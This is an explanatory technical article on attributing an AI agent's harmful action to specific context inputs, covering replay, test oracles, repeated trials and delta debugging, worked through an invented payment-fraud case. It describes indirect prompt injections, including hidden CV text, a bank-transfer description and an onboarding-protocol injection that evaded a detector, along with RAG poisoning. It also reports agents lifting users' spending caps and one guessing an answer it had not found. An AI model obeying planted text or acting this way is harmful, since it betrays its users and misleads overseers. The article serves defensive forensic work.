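# Finding which input made an AI agent misbehave: delta debugging, suspiciousness scores and attribution methods

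## The problem and a worked example

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching a database, answering an email or paying an invoice. The model chooses each action after reading its *context*, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, the outputs of tools and the agent's own earlier steps. If the agent does something harmful, an investigator has to find out which part of the context led to it. An *input* is a piece of the context that can be removed separately, such as an email, a web page, a tool output or a single sentence. *Context attribution* assigns each input a share or a role in producing a particular action.

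### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program runs the requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt plus the latest additions, until the program has to condense the history to fit the model's limit.

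He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the same loop into notation. At step $t$ the context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the agent's past actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ the observations that its tools have returned. The model then draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. An email that the agent opened at step 2 is still part of $H_{30}$, so it can shape a payment made at step 30. And because the model draws its action at random from a distribution, the same context can lead to different actions in different runs, which complicates every method of finding causes.

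One document can redirect the whole process because the model can't reliably distinguish material it should work on from instructions it should follow. In a database, a programmer can mark a value as data, and the engine will then never execute it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Developers do label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, for example, each item has a role, such as "developer" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these labels only make the model less likely to obey a stray document, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

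### Planted instructions, planted falsehoods and honest errors

*Indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that someone plants in material an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may do so. The attacker needs no access to the system. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a bank customer €0.02 with an instruction in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant also read the description, and the instruction could turn its reply into a phishing message.

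Attackers already use the technique to try to steal money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign that had added injections aimed at email agents. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies their users had set and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

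A *knowledge corruption* attack plants false statements, rather than instructions, in a database or memory, and the model gives a wrong answer when it retrieves them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) introduced the attack against retrieval-augmented generation, a common setup in which a program looks up the texts most relevant to a question and places them in the model's context. In the paper's example, the planted texts lead the model to answer "Tim Cook" to the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The search must retrieve each planted text for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. With five such texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from one standard set (the attack success rate).

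Many bad actions involve no attacker. Google's search assistant once recommended glue in pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit, a case *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate debugging. A page with last year's prices can also make an agent act wrongly. In an example from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks for news of a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund, because its memory records high ratings after earlier refunds. The search for the responsible input is the same in all these cases because it depends on how a text affected the agent's behaviour, not on why the text was there.

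### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An investigator may want to know which input caused the action, whether that input is malicious, or which step of the run went wrong. The answer to one question may not answer the others, so a tool built for one can mislead when used for another.

Checking inputs for malice does not reliably find the one that caused the misbehaviour. Researchers at Google who scanned a public archive of web pages for prompt injections found a great deal of harmless text, much of it in research papers, security articles and teaching material that quoted attacks in order to discuss them. An agent could read such a page with no effect on what it does next. The Reddit joke, however, was innocent and still produced the bad advice. Dangerous text can also look harmless. He et al. show an injection written as office routine, in which a "post-onboarding protocol" requires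 the agent to collect all messages from a company's chat channels and send them to an outside address. It contained none of the usual override phrases and got past PromptArmor, a detector of injected text. They conclude that a defence should examine why the agent made a particular tool call, whereas most detectors examine what the text contains.

Failure attribution starts from a failed task and looks for the decisive error among the agent's own steps. *DeFA* (2026), for example, has a language model judge, for each suspect step, whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether substituting it would have turned failure into success. If an agent paid a fraudster, the method might identify the call to the payment tool as the error. That is true and useful to a developer, but it doesn't show which document supplied the account number. Qian and colleagues add that failure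 attribution can't begin when a run ends without a visible error, as with the refund. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) comes closer to finding the cause. It starts from a given action and looks for the earliest step that committed the agent to it.

Delta debugging, suspiciousness scores and attribution methods are used to find what caused an agent to misbehave. Reading the log or asking the agent is not enough to establish the cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a flat log may show that the agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The agent's own account is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that injected instructions can make a model cite the wrong texts as its sources, and He and colleagues warn that a model under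 an attacker's influence can generate a plausible justification after the fact.

### Necessary, sufficient, joint and redundant causes

"The cause" can mean several things even when people agree on the question. An input is *necessary* if the action does not happen without it, and *sufficient* if the action still happens when every other removable input is taken out. Because models behave somewhat randomly, both properties are matters of degree. Qian and colleagues call a sentence necessary if removing it makes the action less likely, and sufficient if the sentence alone gives the action substantial support.

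Inputs form a *joint cause* when they produce the action only together. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller. In one text, Alice is taller than Bob, and in another, Bob is taller than Charlie. The model answers that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither text appears to support that answer when tested on its own.

A *redundant cause* is an input whose removal doesn't change the output because another input leads to the same output. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model is asked for the release date of a television series. The context contains an ordinary sentence giving the date, April 22, 2025, and an injected command to output that date. The model gives the same answer if either one is removed, so a test that removes one text at a time may rule out both as causes.

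Redundancy is common in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap, and *MaxShapley* (2025) starts from the observation that retrieved sources both complement and repeat one another. Attackers also have a reason to add redundant texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG is effective only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. An attacker who wants to be sure of a majority will plant more texts than the attack needs, and then no single planted text is necessary for it to work.

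### The payment agent

The following small, invented example involves all of these difficulties. A company's agent receives a request to pay a supplier €4,800 for October. The payment tool already stores the supplier's correct account, so the agent could make the payment without reading anything else. But it reads eight inputs first.

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's invoice for October |
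| 2 | The purchase order |
| 3 | An email saying that the supplier's bank details are now in a notice |
| 4 | The delivery note |
| 5 | The company's payment policy |
| 6 | The notice, with a new account number |
| 7 | Minutes of a meeting with the supplier |
| 8 | A page of exchange rates |

The agent sends the money to the account in the notice, which belongs to a fraudster. Human bookkeepers fall for the same scheme, usually called business email compromise. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* describes how criminals take over or imitate the email account of a supplier or an executive, then redirect payments or alter bank details.

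The wrong transfer happens only if inputs 3 and 6 are both present. The email gives the agent its only reason to prefer the number in the notice to the account on file, and the notice supplies the only other number. Each input is necessary but not sufficient, so the two are a joint cause. The other six inputs play no part. The eight inputs exclude the developer's instructions and the user's request, which stay in place throughout, although the agent would pay nobody without them. Investigators have to choose which inputs to treat as possible causes. *CausalArmor* (2026), for example, separates the user's request and trusted system text from a set of untrusted spans, one for each tool result, and looks for suspects only among the spans.

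The case is also hard for a detector of malicious text, because neither document orders a payment. Under one of the rules that *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor, another person's bank account number counts as an injection only if the text also instructs the model to leak or misuse it. The notice, judged alone, would probably pass. Blocking unneeded tools would not help either, because the user asked for a payment and the fraud changes only its destination. This is what He and colleagues call a data flow-based attack, one that manipulates the arguments of a tool call the task already requires. They consider it harder to defend against than an attack that needs an extra tool.

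In the first variant, *the copy*, a second copy of the notice replaces the minutes as input 7. The agent now sends the money to the fraudster if it has the email (input 3) and at least one of the two notices (inputs 6 and 7). Input 3 is still necessary, but inputs 6 and 7 are redundant, because removing only one of them does not prevent the transfer. The smallest sets that produce the transfer are now {3, 6} and {3, 7}. If a method reports only one set, removing the notice in that set leaves the other copy in the company's files, where it can still cause the transfer.

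The other variant, *the noisy version*, keeps the original eight inputs, but the wrong transfer happens in only 60% of runs when inputs 3 and 6 are both present. It never happens if either is missing. An investigator who reruns the agent once on the full context has a 40% chance of seeing a correct payment. A wrong transfer shows that the inputs still in the context are enough to cause it, but a correct payment doesn't prove that a necessary input is gone, because it may be due to chance.

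With eight inputs, an investigator could test all $2^8 = 256$ subsets. In the original case, the 64 subsets that contain both inputs 3 and 6 lead to the wrong transfer, and in the copy variant, 96 do. Each further input doubles the number of subsets. A context of 200 texts, the size Wang and colleagues use as an example, has about $10^{60}$ subsets, so a practical method must find the answer with far fewer trials.

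Four families of methods attempt this:

- Search by deletion, of which delta debugging is the best-known form, runs the agent repeatedly on parts of the context and discards whatever the transfer does not need.
- Statistics over repeated runs compare how often each input figured in runs that ended in the wrong transfer and in runs that ended well.
- Removal scores measure how much less likely the transfer becomes when one input, or a chosen combination, is absent.
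- Methods that read the model's internals use attention weights, which show how strongly the model drew on each piece of text, or gradients, which show how sensitive the action's probability is to small changes in that text.

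## Recording the run, replaying it and deciding what counts as failure

Search by deletion, statistics over repeated runs and removal scores all require an investigator to run the agent again. *Replay* means running it from a recorded state, with chosen inputs changed or removed. The investigator then uses a rule called the *test oracle* to decide whether the new run shows the same misbehaviour. For the payment agent, an investigator might restore the moment before the transfer, remove the delivery note, run the model again and check which account it picks. Several choices in these steps can change which input is blamed.

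### What to log

The log must hold the context exactly as the model received it before each decision. A chat transcript is not enough, because the agent's program also adds tool descriptions and stored memories and may have condensed the earlier history. TRACE, the auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), stores this context for every model call. It also stores the request as the program sent it to the model's provider, each memory that entered the context and every change to files in the agent's workspace. It records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because a name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

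Sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, need the same care. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises recording both the settings the investigator asked for and those the program actually sent. The manifest in *PACE* (2026) also lists the random seed and the versions of the agent's code, data and container (the packaged software environment in which the agent runs).

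Each input also needs a label for its origin, such as the tool call that fetched it, the sender or the file path. Without one, an investigator may prove that the notice redirected the payment and still not know who put it in the company's files. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a logging and replay system for teams of agents. SymTrace stores the events of a run as a graph whose links show which events depended on which others. A graph like this could show that the agent opened the notice after reading the email.

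Logging works best from outside the agent. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method that makes the agent write its work as typed steps with their dependencies marked. The agent then solved 75.0% of school mathematics problems, against 88.1% when the same model reasoned freely. A recorder that changes behaviour this much would give unreliable evidence about an incident. TRACE's recorder, by contrast, is hidden from the agent.

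Complete logs contain secrets and personal data. *Chronicle* (2026) therefore removes sensitive values before it writes anything to disk. For the payment agent, each account number would have to get its own replacement, used consistently. If the same dummy number replaced both the supplier's account and the fraudster's, we couldn't determine from a replay whether the agent had paid the right one.

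### Cutting the context into units

*VERSE* (2026) shortens the recorded runs of coding agents and treats each message as one unit, whether it is the task prompt, a model turn or a tool result. Whole tool outputs are convenient units because there are few of them and each has a clear origin, but they are coarse. If the agent read a long web page with one planted sentence, the investigator learns that something on the page mattered, but not which sentence.

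Testing individual sentences locates the cause more precisely, but removing one can destroy the meaning of another. Suppose the email to the payment agent reads, "We have changed banks. The new details are in the notice. Please use them from October." Without the middle sentence, "them" no longer refers to the new details. Documents also repeat themselves, so removing either of two sentences may not stop the failure, even though removing the whole document would. Testing sentences also takes more replays, since eight documents might contain 150 of them. Paragraphs usually keep a reference and its object together, but many tool outputs are tables or structured data without paragraphs.

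A sensible compromise is to start with whole outputs and split only those that prove responsible. If the email has 6 sentences and the notice 10, the second round has 16 units instead of 150. In the copy variant, however, if the first round reports only {3, 6}, the second copy of the notice is never examined.

### Choosing the step to replay

The agent may have decided on the harmful tool call at an earlier step, so replaying only the call can miss the input that caused it. Suppose the payment agent writes "I will use the account in the notice, number ..." at step 9 and calls the payment tool at step 10. An investigator who replays only step 10 can remove the notice and see no change, because the agent's own remark still contains the number. AttriGuard avoids this by masking the agent's earlier reasoning, but the investigator could instead replay step 9.

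*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a way to find that step. The method supports five interventions: resampling the agent's action, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history and swapping the model. To locate the decision, it keeps all actions before step $k$ fixed, resamples the action at $k$ and lets the agent continue, repeating this many times. The effect of step $k$ is the change in the rate of bad outcomes. But resampling one step also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. The method therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the noisy version of the payment case, resampling at step 9 or earlier leads to a correct payment 40% of the time. If resampling at step 10 never does, the method picks step 9.

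The evidence for the method is limited. It found the decisive step in an artificial three-step run with a known answer. A companion method, which divides responsibility among steps, assigned shares of 0.44 and 0.45 to two steps that caused a failure only together, and about 0 to a third. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools, so the results don't show how well either method works on a deployed agent.

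*Before the Fall* compares prefixes, a prefix being the run up to a given step. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the agent fails if it continues from step $t$. A *delta minimal failing prefix* is, roughly, the shortest one for which

$$\Delta_t = F(t) - F(0)$$

is large, so that the agent is much more likely to fail from there than from the start. The experiments used 120 simulated tasks involving calendars, refunds and orders, files and email, and inventory, with agents built on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models under four tool interfaces. Among 25 natural failures, the method found such a prefix in 13. In 5, the failure belonged to the starting point, and 7 gave unstable results on replay. It did worse on 50 runs in which the researchers had deliberately disturbed the evidence, the memory or the arguments of a tool call. Only 7 yielded a prefix, while 20 were failures from the start and 23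 were unstable.

A prefix also can't expose a bad document that the agent would read anyway. In the original payment case, the email and the notice are in the company's files from the start. An agent restarted at step 0 reads them again and pays the fraudster again, so $F(0)$ is already 1 and no later step can raise it.

CausalFlow instead looks for a step that someone could repair. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three corrected versions. The method substitutes each in turn, works out what would follow, and gives the step a responsibility score of 1 if any version turns failure into success. Across school mathematics, programming, web search questions and medical browsing, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) for about $85 in model calls. Only the programming repairs were actually run, and a language model judged whether the others would have worked. Bonagiri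 and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing sets by hand and confirmed 90.9% of the clear cases for web search and 86.2% for medical browsing. The model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer. Without that answer, the success rate of its proposals fell by 21 percentage points on the web search questions.

A successful repair does not prove that the corrected step caused the failure, because a good correction late in a run may compensate for an earlier error. Taking the best of three attempts also makes success by chance more likely. If a failed run had a 20% chance of succeeding with no useful correction, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 49% of the time. Like other forms of failure attribution, CausalFlow traces failures to steps rather than inputs.

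Finding the decisive step by experiment takes a lot of computation. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each, which took about 331 continuations per run. The largest drop in that chance came early, at a median of 28% of the way through. Asking a model to pick the step from the transcript takes far less computation, but four frontier models acting as judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. In simulations based on the measured runs, even the full set of continuations recovered the exact step only 28% of the time, partly because the chance of success fell gradually in most runs.

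Investigating a harmful action is easier because the action is already known. The investigator can start at the tool call, read what the agent wrote just before it, and move further back only if that text already determines the outcome.

### Holding the history fixed or running the task again

An investigator can keep the recorded history fixed and have the model make one decision again, or rerun the whole task without the suspect input. Full reruns diverge because each action determines what the agent reads next. If an agent repeats its earlier choice 95% of the time at each of 30 steps, only 21% of reruns make all the same choices as the original run.

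Luan and colleagues compared complete reruns with replays that fix the beginning of the run, using 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems. For the replays, SymTrace restarts the system, checks each request against the log and returns the recorded answer until it reaches the chosen point, after which everything runs live. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and replays did so 81% of the time. The advantage of replays was 10 percentage points when the fixed part contained two or three events and 26 when it contained nine or more. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

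These runs all used a temperature of zero, which should in principle make a model always choose the most likely token. But *Delta Debugging for LLM-Integrated Systems* notes that most popular models still give varying outputs. Shah attributes this to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way providers process many customers' requests together. A fixed seed does not solve the problem on a hosted service either. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable calls gave the same answer. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls.

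The choice between a fixed history and a fresh run also affects what the investigator can learn. Suppose the payment agent opened the notice only because the email mentioned it. With a fixed history, the investigator can delete the email, leave the notice in place, and learn that the model needed both documents in front of it to choose the wrong account. In a fresh run without the email, the agent never opens the notice. That run shows what would have happened if the email had never arrived, but it can't separate the email's direct influence on the payment from its role in leading the agent to the notice. Fixed-history replay is therefore better for finding responsible inputs, but it can create histories that could never have occurred, such as one in which the agent opens a notice it had no reason to look for.

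### Simulating the tools and restoring the state

An investigator can replay a single decision without working tools, by reading the model's proposed call and not executing it. Longer replays need working tools, but using live ones is dangerous because a hundred replays with the real payment tool could send the fraudster €480,000.

An investigator can replay part of the run using recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every model response under a fingerprint of the complete request and returns it whenever the same request recurs. Removing an input changes the request, so no stored response matches and the model has to generate a new one. The model may then try to open a document that it never opened in the original run, for which there is no recorded result. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore calls for an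 explicit rule for unmatched tool calls, and for resetting any simulated data that an agent could have changed.

A simulated environment can answer calls that the original agent never made. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built one that imitates the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Before changing anything in a recorded run, their program repeats every earlier action and checks that each tool output matches the record byte for byte. Ordinary software is harder to replay exactly. Shen and colleagues rebuilt 70 of 94 coding runs in fresh containers and discarded the other 24, which printed values that differed each time.

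A saved state can also look complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all these runs, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the fault. A better check is to replay the recorded run unchanged and compare it with the log step by step.

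### What to put in place of a removed input

Deleting an input also shortens the context, moves later material up and leaves references to text that is no longer there. If the investigator deletes the notice, for example, the email still announces new bank details. The agent might search for them or ask the user, and neither response shows what it would have done in an ordinary month. Deleting a tool result can also prevent the replay from running, because model interfaces commonly reject a history in which a tool call has no result.

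A neutral placeholder preserves the format and, if it has the same number of tokens, the length. But neutral text is hard to write. "Content removed" may make an agent cautious enough to stop, while a bland invented page may make it less cautious. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues with models playing repeated social dilemmas. Replacing nearly all of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The placeholder should also keep the role of the text it replaces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite work by Chen and colleagues in which an identical false claim appeared either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, tool or memory. Changing only the label shifted the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

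Removing the instructions but keeping the facts tests only whether the agent obeyed a command in the text. That is useful for an ordinary prompt injection, but for the payment agent it would wrongly suggest that the notice was harmless. The notice contains no command, so the stripped version still has the fraudster's account number and the agent still sends the money there. A better substitute here is the same notice with the supplier's real account number. If the agent then pays correctly, the number in the notice determined where the money went. However, someone has to write each such version, and a model asked to do it may alter other facts.

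An investigator can test a replacement by applying it to an input with no plausible role in the misbehavior, such as the page of exchange rates. If the agent then behaves differently, the replacement itself is affecting the result.

### Deciding whether the misbehaviour has recurred

The test oracle should describe the particular misbehaviour under study, not failure in general. Suppose the rule for the payment agent is "the supplier did not receive €4,800". An agent that gives up because its context no longer makes sense also meets this condition, so a search could return inputs that merely confuse it. *VERSE* guards against this by accepting a shortened run only if it fails the same tests as the full one. Even so, in 5 of the 235 shortened failures it accepted, the agent had made no edits and the tests still failed.

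The simplest oracle counts a replay as a failure only if it makes exactly the same tool call as the original run. This check takes little compute and produces few false alarms, but it misses a wrong transfer if the model puts spaces in the account number, words the payment reference differently or splits the sum in two. Each miss makes a set of inputs that caused the failure look harmless. Matching the intent and the arguments that make the action harmful is usually better. For the payment agent, the rule could flag any call to the payment tool whose destination, ignoring spaces, is the fraudster's account. The investigator still has to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a payment to some third account.

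When several actions together cause harm, the oracle can inspect the final state of the system. Canale and Soulis check refunds to the cent, along with cancellations, stock movements and required emails. They tested their checker on 720 generated tasks, where a correct solution always passed and an agent that did nothing always failed. Any oracle should pass a similar test before the replays begin. It should flag the recorded incident, but not a correct payment or an agent that does nothing.

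Some misbehaviour, such as hinting at confidential plans in an email, has no fixed form, so a language model may have to judge whether it occurred. Luan and colleagues used one to decide whether a replay had reproduced the original failure, and audited 72 of its verdicts. They agreed with 64, were unsure about 3 and found 5 wrong, all of them cases where the judge had missed a genuine reproduction. In CausalFlow's browsing tasks, an audit found that the judge had instead accepted repairs that did not work.

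A correct final answer can also mislead. Luan and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. In one rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, even though the original fault remained. It admitted that it had not found the data and had relied on general historical patterns.

### How many times to repeat each test

The noisy version of the payment case, with its 60% failure rate, calls for repeated tests. The investigator can replay each reduced context several times and count it as failing if any replay shows the wrong transfer. If the replays are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ of them include at least one failure is

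$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a set of inputs causes a failure in 60% of runs, five repeats have a 99% chance of showing at least one failure. That chance falls to 83% at a 30% failure rate and 41% at a 10% rate. Reaching 99% takes 13 repeats at a 30% rate and 44 at 10%. Five correct payments in a row are therefore weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure rates above about 45% with 95% confidence.

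Failing sets need fewer replays than harmless ones, because the investigator can stop at the first wrong transfer. In the noisy version, a failing set takes 1.65 replays on average and a harmless one always takes five. A search that tests 20 failing sets, with up to five replays each, has a 19% chance of missing at least one. Allowing up to nine replays lowers that to below 1%. In methods such as delta debugging (ddmin), where each result determines the next test, one miss can misdirect the rest of the search.

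If the agent sometimes misbehaves without the suspect input, a single wrong transfer no longer proves that the set being tested is responsible. Suppose the fraudster's number has also reached the agent's memory from an earlier task, so that 10% of runs go wrong even without the email and the notice. Five repeats of a harmless set will then show at least one wrong transfer 41% of the time, and the investigator will wrongly blame the set. Similarly, if the judge raises a false alarm in 5% of runs, the investigator will wrongly blame 23% of harmless sets after five repeats of each.

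The remedy is to measure how often the agent fails without the suspect input and to require a clearly higher failure rate with it. The table compares a set of inputs on which the agent fails 60% of the time with a harmless set on which it fails 10% of the time.

| Repeats | Wrong transfers required | Responsible set detected | Harmless set wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 5 | 2 | 91% | 8% |
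| 10 | 4 | 95% | 1.3% |
| 18 | 6 | 99% | 0.6% |

A background rate of 10% thus raises the number of replays needed for a reliable test from 5 to 18. The number rises steeply as the failure rates with and without the input get closer. Telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 200 replays with the input and 200 without it, at the usual standard of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

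Background rates can be high. In one mathematics setting tested in *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed without any correction. An investigator who had removed an input before the replay would have wrongly credited the removal with those recoveries. Canale and Soulis guard against this with a paired placebo: they replay the agent's original action five times, using the same procedure as for the corrected action, and subtract its success rate from that of the corrected action.

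They also exclude runs whose outcome is unstable under replay. A failure qualifies only if the agent recovers unaided in at most 20% of its replays, and a success only if it recurs in at least 80%. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 qualified. The filter makes the benchmark cleaner but favours failures that are easy to reproduce. A company investigating a €4,800 loss has to work with the incident it had, and if that incident is unstable, it will have to pay for extra replays.

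## Delta debugging: searching for a minimal set of responsible inputs

An investigator who can replay a run and recognise the failure still has to choose which sets of inputs to test. *Delta debugging* starts from the full context, which produces the failure, and repeatedly discards inputs that can be removed while the failure persists. It stops when removing any single remaining input would make the failure disappear.

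### Origins

Delta debugging began with a familiar software problem, a program that worked yesterday and fails today. Andreas Zeller ran into it when a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working for him after other programmers had changed 178,000 lines. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a search that found the one responsible change within a few hours. The search started from the differences, or deltas, between the working and failing versions, which give the method its name.

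Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, applied the idea to program inputs and set out the standard algorithm, *ddmin*. In one case, the Mozilla web browser crashed when a user printed a certain page. Their program reduced a recording of 95 user actions to the 3 needed to cause the crash, and the page's 896 lines of code to one. This took 139 automatic test runs, or 35 minutes on a PC of the time. In a retrospective with the same title, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2025) describe reducing program inputs as the method's most popular application. An agent's context is also a program input, so the algorithm carries over with little change, except that an unpredictable agent requires repeated tests.

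### How ddmin works

Let $c$ be a set of inputs that produces the failure, and $n$ the number of parts the search divides it into. At the start, $c$ is the whole context and $n = 2$.

1. Divide $c$ into $n$ parts of roughly equal size and test each part alone. If one produces the failure, it becomes the new $c$. Set $n$ back to 2 and start again.
2. Otherwise, test the complements, which means $c$ without each part in turn. If one still produces the failure, it becomes the new $c$. Lower $n$ by one, but not below 2, and start again. The remaining parts keep their size.
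3. If no test has shown the failure, double $n$ (or set it to the number of inputs in $c$, if that is smaller) and start again with smaller parts.
4. Stop when every part is a single input and no test shows the failure.

The search tests small parts because one that fails on its own lets it discard most of the context at once. Small parts rarely fail, so the search alternates them with large complements, which are much more likely to fail but let it discard only a little. The program stores every result, so it never tests the same set twice.

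Zeller and Hildebrandt allow a test three outcomes: the failure occurs, it does not occur, or the result is *unresolved*. For example, a run would be unresolved if the agent stopped to ask what to do because the investigator had deleted the invoice. ddmin never reduces to an unresolved set, so it treats this outcome like a correct run, but recording it separately shows how many tests were uninformative.

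In the best case, a single input is responsible and every set containing it fails. Delta debugging then works as a binary search and takes at most $2\log_2 n$ tests for a context of $n$ inputs. In the worst case, it takes $n^2 + 3n$ tests. For a context of 200 texts, that is at most about 15 tests in the best case and 40,600 in the worst. Zeller and Hildebrandt's cases took far fewer tests than the worst case. Reducing a 755-character C program that crashed the compiler GCC to 77 characters took 733 tests, compared with a worst case of more than 570,000.

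### What the result guarantees

The final set is *1-minimal*: it produces the failure, and removing any one of its members makes the failure disappear. In symbols, a set $c'$ is 1-minimal if

$$\text{test}(c') = \text{fail} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{test}(c' \setminus \{x\}) \neq \text{fail} \ \text{ for every } x \in c'.$$

1-minimality guarantees only that removing any one input from the set stops the failure. A smaller set elsewhere in the context may also produce the failure, and ruling that out could require testing every subset. The failure may also persist if the investigator removes two inputs from the set together. This second case can't happen if the failure is *monotone*, meaning that adding inputs to a failing set never stops the failure. If a smaller part of the final set still failed, putting back all but one of the missing inputs would give another failing set, but the search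 has already shown that removing any one input stops the failure.

The guarantee also depends on the units the search deletes. In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) describe a 95 KiB C program that crashes GCC. Delta debugging, deleting bytes, ran 232,803 tests and stopped with 45,061 bytes, not counting white space. It could not remove any single remaining byte, because almost any deletion broke a word or left a bracket unmatched. Their own tool, which deletes whole words and bracketed passages, needed 3,023 tests and left 151 bytes. A search that deletes half-sentences from an agent's context could stall in the same way.

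### The search on the payment agent

In the original payment case, where the email (input 3) and the notice (input 6) are a joint cause, ddmin runs as follows.

| Test | Inputs in the context | Wrong transfer? | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Divides into four parts |
| 3 | 1, 2 | No | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | No | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | No | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | No | Turns to complements |
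| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Discards 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Discards 7 and 8, then divides into single inputs |
| 10 | 3 | No | |
| 11 | 4 | No | |
| 12 | 5 | No | |
| 13 | 6 | No | Turns to complements |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discards 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes | Discards 5 and stops |

The search can stop at test 16 because tests 10 and 13 showed that neither input is enough alone. The 16 distinct tests exclude two preliminary ones, which confirm that the agent fails with the full context but not with an empty one. The noisy version requires running each test five times, so the 16 tests take 80 model calls, or about 67 if the investigator stops repeating a test at the first wrong transfer.

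With eight inputs, ddmin takes more tests than removing one input at a time. An investigator using the simpler method, keeping each removal after which the agent still made the wrong transfer, would reach the same answer in 8 tests, or 10 with a final check that nothing more can be removed. In longer contexts, ddmin needs fewer tests. With two joint causes in different halves of the context, each doubling of its length adds only six to eight tests. A context of 256 inputs would take between 44 and 58 tests, against at least 256 for removal one at a time. The two methods need about the same number of tests at around 32 inputs.

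When test results are noisy, a false alarm does more damage to the search than a missed failure. If all five repeats of test 16 happened to end in a correct payment, the search would keep the payment policy (input 5) and report {3, 5, 6}, which is too large but still contains the cause. If a wrong transfer occurred by chance in test 1, the search would permanently discard the notice and continue among inputs 1 to 4, none of which could redirect the payment. The investigator should therefore rerun the final set several times before believing it.

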